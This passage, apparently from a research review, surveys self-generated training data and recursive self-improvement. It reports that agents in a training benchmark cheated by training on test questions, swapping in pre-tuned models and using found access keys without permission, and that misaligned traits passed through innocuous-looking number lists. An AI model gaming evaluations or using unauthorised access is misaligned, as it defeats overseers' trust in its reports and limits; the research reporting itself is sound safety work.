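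One cause may be uneven learning. In school mathematics, training on ordinary synthetic data made Llama-3-8B better at problems about money and data, where it was already strong, but worse at algebra and reasoning about time. This resembles the drift towards easy problems in training loops that use a checker.

Luo and colleagues continued KITE for nine rounds with Llama-3.2-3B, and all four scores kept rising, though by smaller and smaller amounts. This is a longer run of improvement than in most language-model loops, but much of its stability comes from the setup, in which the human data stayed in every training set, each round restarted from the base model, and a stronger model supplied corrections. The researchers acknowledge that those corrections make the process partly distillation.

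### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Training data written by a model can pass on traits that checking for correct answers doesn't reveal. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy said "owl" 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

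Harmful traits also carried over. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to write insecure code and behaved badly in other ways as a result. Although the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists, students trained on those lists still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with under 1% for students of a normal teacher.

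Transfer mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different starting models. A simplified calculation suggests why a shared start matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ, and the student takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on some text. With squared error, the step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, where J records how much each output changes with each weight. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

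$$\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\Delta = \lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. This guarantee doesn't hold if the student starts from different weights, because the same outputs may then correspond to a different direction.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student must share a starting point, because both must turn the same bias into the same slight changes in output. It notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing text destroys the signal. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports exceptions. It compares students trained on number lists from biased teachers with control students trained on lists from unbiased models. Most of the students were small Pythia models, and the last row pairs Pythia with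 OLMo, a model of a different design.

| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than any control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
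| Different design | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared start makes the effect much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. The largest transfers between different Pythia models often appeared only after training had gone on long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

Part of the signal was in how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%. The results with shuffled numbers came from larger models already trained to follow instructions, so where the signal lies may depend on the model.

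Developers also use a form of distillation that passes on more information per example. The student writes the text, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next token. In 26 of 30 pairs of different models, this transferred a preference for bears, even though the researchers had screened the text for words related to bears. The effect was much smaller when they also removed animal names from the probabilities, which means the student had learned much of the preference from the probabilities of those names.

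These results suggest that traits can pass most easily between rounds of training that share a pretrained model, such as the rounds of Llama 3. Numbers would transfer traits less effectively to a model with new starting weights. But Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through ordinary text, even after filters had removed explicit references to those preferences.

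### When a bias grows from round to round

A trait that is passed on once doesn't necessarily grow. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early and fairly small OpenAI model, on 1,518 American news articles split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Each later generation was trained on articles the previous one wrote. A separate classifier labelled 53.7% of the first model's articles as right-leaning. That share rose to 67.6% in generation 6 and then levelled off, while the writing became less coherent.

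GPT-2 generated its articles deterministically, with no random sampling, which may have contributed. This can turn a slight tendency into a fixed choice. If a model gives one phrase a 54% probability and another 46%, without sampling it will pick the first every time.

Keeping a random 10% of the real articles in each round's training lowered the right-leaning share to 41.9% by generation 10. Wang and colleagues also ran a loop that started with only centrist articles, and its centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even when they kept real articles. All the real articles in that loop were centrist, so the model was moving closer to its original data, though Wang and colleagues treat the rise as a failure to prevent bias.

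Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) found in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* that bias can grow before general ability drops. They trained a small Qwen model for five rounds on biographies it had completed itself, with each round continuing from the previous weights. They measured the gap between its recognition of men's and women's occupations. After one round, the gap had risen from 13.2 to 15.8, while the model's score on a general-knowledge test had barely changed. By round five, the gap was 19.4 and the knowledge score had fallen from 42.1% to 32.1%.

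The gap didn't grow consistently, however. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and was back to 13.5 by the fifth. The model's knowledge score had fallen to 24.6% by then, so the smaller gap hardly indicates a better model.

### Seven traits over repeated training

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested a wider range of traits on newer models. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The seven traits were mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users), misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment, which included giving reckless advice. They used a small set of examples to give a model one of these traits, trained a fresh copy of the original model on its output, and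 repeated the process with each new model's output.

GPT-4o-mini scored each generation from 1 to 100 on how strongly it showed the trait. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score rose at least 15 points above the first model's.

Traits mostly stayed level or faded under ordinary fine-tuning on question-and-answer examples. With enough examples, the bliss trait persisted for at least 20 cycles without growing. The researchers also trained on free-form documents for three of the traits, and this amplified the trait in 12 of 270 trials.

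The few increases were fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when it was introduced with 24 examples, but almost disappeared when it was introduced with 26. Roe and colleagues repeated the 24-example run ten times with the same first model and new random seeds, and none of the repeats matched the original increase. For sycophancy, five of ten repeats matched the original increase. When they also retrained the first model, no repeat reproduced the increase for either trait.

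Chance probably plays a large part in these results. If 60% of a model's documents show a trait, the share in a sample will typically be off by about nine points with 30 documents, compared with 1.5 points with 1,000. The clearest increases in document training came with 30 documents per cycle and disappeared with 50. The figure of 12 in 270 comes from a deliberate search through small datasets, so it isn't an estimate of how often commercial training would amplify a trait.

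Preference training gave different results. Roe and colleagues used DPO with the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, to imitate users who always prefer the newest version. Superstitious optimism and bliss grew across many settings, sometimes to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights. Traits mostly didn't grow if each cycle restarted from the original model. The one exception combined a constant step size with a large dataset, and its increase stopped after the second cycle.

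DPO's exact solution shows where the difference comes from. Let p₀ be the original model and λ the strength of the penalty for moving away from the model that starts the round. With continued training, the next model is

$$p_{t+1}\;\propto\; p_t\left(\frac{p_t}{p_0}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

SPIN's loop settles when the model's answers match its dataset, but this formula compares the model with the original model and pushes it harder the further it has moved from that starting point. Suppose a trait appears in 20% of the original model's answers and 30% of the next model's. With λ = 1, the next three rounds raise it to 42%, 68% and 95%.

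If each round restarts, p₀ replaces the first p_t on the right-hand side, and with λ = 1 the trait stays at 30%. With a smaller λ, the trait would grow even with restarts if training reached the exact solution. The formula therefore explains why continued training strengthens the trait more than restarting does, but it doesn't predict the size of the effect.

Amplification often made the models visibly worse. One superstitious model ended up replying almost entirely in lucky emojis, and a misaligned model's documents became short and repetitive. But under continued DPO, the judge's coherence scores often stayed high even as sentences became much shorter, so a developer who relied on the scores could miss the change.

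Roe and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how many cycles of preference training build on one another. They also recommend tracking traits that people tend to reward, such as flattery and excessive caution. Their experiments used small datasets and single-question conversations, so they do not show whether restarting would protect a commercial model whose users keep rewarding the same trait.

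## Systems that direct their own retraining, and the argument from precedent

In most of the loops described so far, the model supplied the training data and people decided the rest, including the training method, its settings and when to stop. Since 2025, researchers have begun handing some of those decisions to language models, though people still choose the goal and the test.

### SEAL

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a language model writes the material for its own fine-tuning, in pieces called self-edits. For a Wikipedia passage, the self-edit is a list of statements that follow from the text. For a visual puzzle, it is a set of choices, such as which rotated or resized copies of the examples to train on and how large the training steps should be.

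SEAL has an inner loop that tests self-edits and an outer loop that teaches the model to write better ones. One round on the passages has three steps:

1. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages.
2. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on each self-edit, three times with different random seeds, and asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text.
3. The outer loop keeps the best self-edit for each passage and fine-tunes the model to write self-edits like those 50.

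The outer loop applies ReST-EM to self-edits instead of solutions to mathematics problems. Training continues from the original model, not from the test copies, so the next round's model is better at writing self-edits but hasn't learned the facts in the passages.

The table shows how many questions Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly after learning from one passage, or from 200 passages in a single training run.

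| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and notes after two rounds of SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

With one passage, about half of the gain came from adding notes the model wrote before any training in how to write them. With 200 passages, the two rounds of SEAL added only 2.8 points to the gain from those notes. Zweiger and colleagues emphasise that SEAL beat GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The lead of 4.4 points with 200 passages is better evidence for this than the lead of 0.7 points with one passage, which could easily be chance on 974 questions. Further rounds brought diminishing returns.

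On the puzzles, a Llama model with one billion parameters succeeded with 20% of its self-edits before training and 72.5% afterwards. The test had eight puzzles with five self-edits each, so successes rose from 8 to 29 out of 40. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and one configuration designed by people solved them all.

SEAL forgets earlier material as its weight updates accumulate. Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, retesting it on the earlier passages each time. Accuracy on those gradually declined but didn't collapse. SEAL had no protection against this, and the main experiments avoided the problem by testing each self-edit on a fresh copy of the model.

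Testing the self-edits also takes a lot of computing time. Each test requires fine-tuning a model and questioning it, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round needs 750 tests, or about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. The loop also depends on an outside signal, because each passage must come with questions and correct answers. The researchers suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the passage in view.

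*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. Both papers restrict self-edits to training data and settings, which they feed into a fixed update procedure.

### Agents that train other models

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, search the web and react to the results. An agent can therefore do work that SEAL leaves to people, such as finding data and writing the training code.

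*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can train small base models. Each agent got one such model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one graphics processor. It could use any training method, but it couldn't train on the test questions or substitute another model. The full test combined four base models with seven benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, programming and health advice.

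The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' weighted average score from 7.5% without training to 23.2%. The versions tuned by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. Agents improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had reached only 9.9%.

Some of the gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the expected form, since the untrained models reached 18.1% when the researchers showed them a few worked examples. *EvoMaster* (2026) reports a similar case, in which an agent trained a model for a graduate-level science test and its first attempt scored zero. After the agent changed the format of the training data, the model scored 30.1% on the full test, where guessing would give 25%.

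Agents did beat the developers on a few narrow tasks. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own tuned version. But the agent had trained the model only for that test, while Google had tuned its version for many uses.

Some agents also cheated by training on test questions, downloading models that others had already tuned, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Another language model checked for broken rules, and any run it flagged got the base model's score.

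Newer agents do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models, scored 36.5% after GPT-5.6 Sol trained it, compared with 4.5% before training and 44.8% for the official version. The model trained by the agent beat the official one at calling functions, 93.5% to 84.0%, but scored well below it on competition mathematics and writing.

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, trained a model to be this kind of agent. Frontier models worked on training tasks from a set of 281, and a filter kept 324 sessions that produced a measurable improvement without cheating or obvious mistakes. Fine-tuning on these sessions, a form of distillation from the stronger models, raised the PostTrainBench score of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 13.1 to 30.0, about level with GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The result shows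 that a model can be trained to get better at training other models, a skill that a self-improving system would need, but this agent trained much smaller models rather than itself.

### A-Evolve-Training

PostTrainBench gives agents a few hours to train models of up to four billion parameters. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test from Amazon, in which a system of agents spent several weeks training a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public logic-puzzle contest.

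In each of four rounds, eight agents worked separately. One ran the baseline to measure random variation, and the other seven each explored a different change, for example to the data mixture or the training schedule. Another agent summarised the results, and a "meta agent" then rewrote the search instructions for the next round.

| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe, written by people | 0.79 | 0.80 |
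| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final score put the system eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, just behind the top human entry at 0.87.

In the third round, agents found ways to raise the internal score sharply, mainly on equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score barely moved. The meta agent then asked for changes that might raise the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one. Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system changed its view of what counted as evidence. But its fixed instructions already required it to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores, so the episode mainly shows the value of an outside signal. The majority-vote loops that ended up answering "1" to every problem had a similar gap between internal and true scores, but nothing inside those loops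 could reveal it.

Before the first round, people chose the base model and the contest, built and checked a working set of data, training and evaluation code, and wrote the rules that the meta agent could not change. The researchers also replaced an earlier design, in which specialised agents passed unfinished work to each other, after it failed. The claim that no human was in the loop applies only to the period after this preparation.

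Every round also started from the same model and code, rather than from an earlier winner's weights, so only the instructions and the record of results carried over. If generations are counted as separately trained models, the final model was one generation from the starting model.

The paper gives no total cost. It describes the trials as "multi-week" training runs in one place and says in another that feedback takes hours or days. It reports a single campaign, in which the system consulted the leaderboard between rounds, so it chose its recipes partly by using the same leaderboard that was used to score them. A final gain of 0.01 is weak evidence under those conditions. The same system completed runs on models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but Shi and colleagues had no human results to compare them with.

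### Whether an improved model has run the next round

In *A-Evolve-Training*, the agents managed the training of the Nemotron model. The feedback would be fully recursive only if a model managed its own retraining and the retrained model then managed the next round.

*The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans* (2026) describes a longer chain, which an agent started without being told to. The agent had six labelled tiles of a map and 4,194 unlabelled ones. It trained a model to label the rest, trained a student on those labels, and continued for eight generations, each starting from the previous student's weights. The score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, rose every time, from 56.7 to 61.9. The agent also wrote scripts that ran the last generation without it. But the improving model could only label images, so it did not make the agent better at research,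 and an outside verifier picked the teacher for each generation.

SEAL and the Lua loop come closer, because the model from one round writes the training material for the next. But people wrote the code that runs the training in both. Schröder found that the Lua loop's third adapter failed 14% to 30% of the exam questions its predecessor had answered correctly, even though it had trained on all the earlier data and more. The loop produced no gain for a 27-billion-parameter agent or on tasks involving whole code repositories.

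Other systems described as recursive improve the software around a model. STOP, which *Dalek* (2026) summarises, uses a language model to improve programs, then has the improving program work on its own code. Average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models, so the loop needed a good enough model to start with. *The Trinity* (2026) reports four rounds of improvement in an agent that kept the same underlying model. The agent's average score on unseen tests rose from 42.1 to 64.1, but about 70% of that gain came in the first round.

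As with the Lua loop, it is hard to show that later rounds benefit from earlier ones. *RSI-Opt* (2026) lets each generation of an agent inherit procedures and tools, but acknowledges that measuring the value of this inheritance would require a comparison with independent attempts on the same budget. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) sets out a stricter test. A single run has to produce several improvements in a row, with the same evaluation budget for every version, and the gains have to hold on tasks not used for selection. The result also has to compete with a strong human-developed agent.

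### The argument from game programs

Self-play in games is the best-known precedent for fast improvement without human data. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017, the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky used this precedent to revisit his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. "Foom" is their word for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities. Yudkowsky had argued that one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, while Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements by many groups.

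Yudkowsky stressed that AlphaGo Zero passed the best humans after three days of self-play, with no human games and a simpler design than earlier versions. He concluded that the skills people had accumulated over centuries were easy to surpass. He also argued that a single lab could get ahead without buying specialised parts from a large market of other developers.

Hanson replied that innovations vary in size and large ones are rare, so we should expect a striking example now and then. One capable system with a simple design also provides little evidence about how complex a system must be to do many different things well. Better evidence would have to come from the strongest broad systems.

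AlphaGo Zero supports Yudkowsky's view of how fast AI can improve, but it is a poor example of self-improvement in his sense. Yudkowsky said that most of his 2008 argument was about what happens when a process of improvement is applied to itself, whereas people designed AlphaGo Zero's network, search and training method, and the program never altered them. The example also counts against the idea that one lab would keep a lasting lead, because developers elsewhere reproduced the approach in Leela Zero and greatly reduced the computation it needed in KataGo.

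Later language models provide some evidence for both views. One general design now handles conversation, programming and mathematics, which favours Yudkowsky's view that powerful systems can be simple. But these models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so accumulated human knowledge mattered far more than it did in Go.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that progress from imitating people is running out and that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their examples include AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated some 100 million more. For tasks outside mathematics, they propose rewards based on measurable results, such as a student's exam scores or a patient's heart rate.

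AlphaProof and AlphaGo Zero both had an exact way to check each attempt with little computation. An agent that gives health advice could use heart rate as a real outside signal, but heart rate responds to many things besides the advice, and health may take months to change. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and a health agent can't gather results from patients at that rate. Silver and Sutton's argument is therefore strongest for fields with good simulators or checkers, and much less certain for the rest.

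Training AI models falls in between. A benchmark gives a fairly exact score, but each score requires a training run. Benchmark scores are also more likely to mislead than results decided by the rules of Go, as the cheating agents and the misleading internal test in *A-Evolve-Training* both showed.

### What developers claimed in 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects many of the companies' claims about how AI contributes to building its successors. The lead author works at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities.

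| Source | Claim | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Staff estimate that Claude makes them about four times as productive | Research work, by self-report |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Engineers merge about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024 | Research work, by volume |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models | Research judgement |
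| OpenAI, July 2026 | The share of research computation that goes to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months | Resources spent on AI research work |

All four claims concern research work, as does Anthropic's statement about the share of its research that Claude leads. Disclosures about model-written training data, such as Qwen's, are separate claims.

The claims are also hard to translate into estimates of progress. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, but an earlier METR study found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. More lines of code doesn't necessarily mean better models. OpenAI's figure measures spending, and a share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less.

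Cunningham and colleagues report that, in tests, recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but the models rarely solved complex debugging problems.

Forecasts differ widely too. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In August 2025, METR had asked a related question, whether the growth rate of effective computation, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) 8%.

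### Does the feedback sustain itself?

AI can speed up AI research without setting off a process that keeps accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep getting faster with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times u\times k>1$$

Here g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, or how quickly the computation needed for a given level of ability falls. The term g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, so the ratio of their growth rates is 1. The last factor, k, is how many points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. They estimate that k is 6.5. The middle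 factor, u, is the proportional increase in research effort that each extra point brings.

The product exceeds 1 only if u is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Suppose AI gave researchers no benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end. Then

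$$u=\frac{\ln 4}{16}\approx 0.09$$

or 9% per point, which is below the threshold. In this model, each point of progress eventually leads to a little over half a point more, so the feedback amplifies other sources of progress but can't continue without them. Productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over those 16 points to reach the threshold. With the survey's figures of 1.4 to 2 times, u is only 2% to 4%.

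The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the fourfold estimate would pass it. They stress that the calculation is rough and that u has probably been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

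Other limits could appear as the process speeds up. Suppose training has two necessary parts that use the same amount of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that part's computation to zero, training would still need half as much computation as before, and progress would stall until something improved the other part. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. Abilities useful for improving algorithms could therefore grow quickly while broader ones lag behind.

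Data could be one of the bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of what looks like algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of web text and more material written for later stages of training. If so, past growth in efficiency overstates what automated researchers could achieve by improving algorithms alone. Filtering web text also seems to be a one-time gain. Other researchers they cite conclude that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data, which would make data less of a limit.

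Zweiger and colleagues cite a projection that leading models will have trained on all public human text by 2028, and expect further progress to depend on models generating their own useful data. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think that automation could increase the supply of data for later training stages, and that AI could help design the tasks and checks used in reinforcement learning. The Lean loop shows that this can work for 200 rounds when a program can verify every answer. For questions that no program can check, adding more model-written data could also add more errors.
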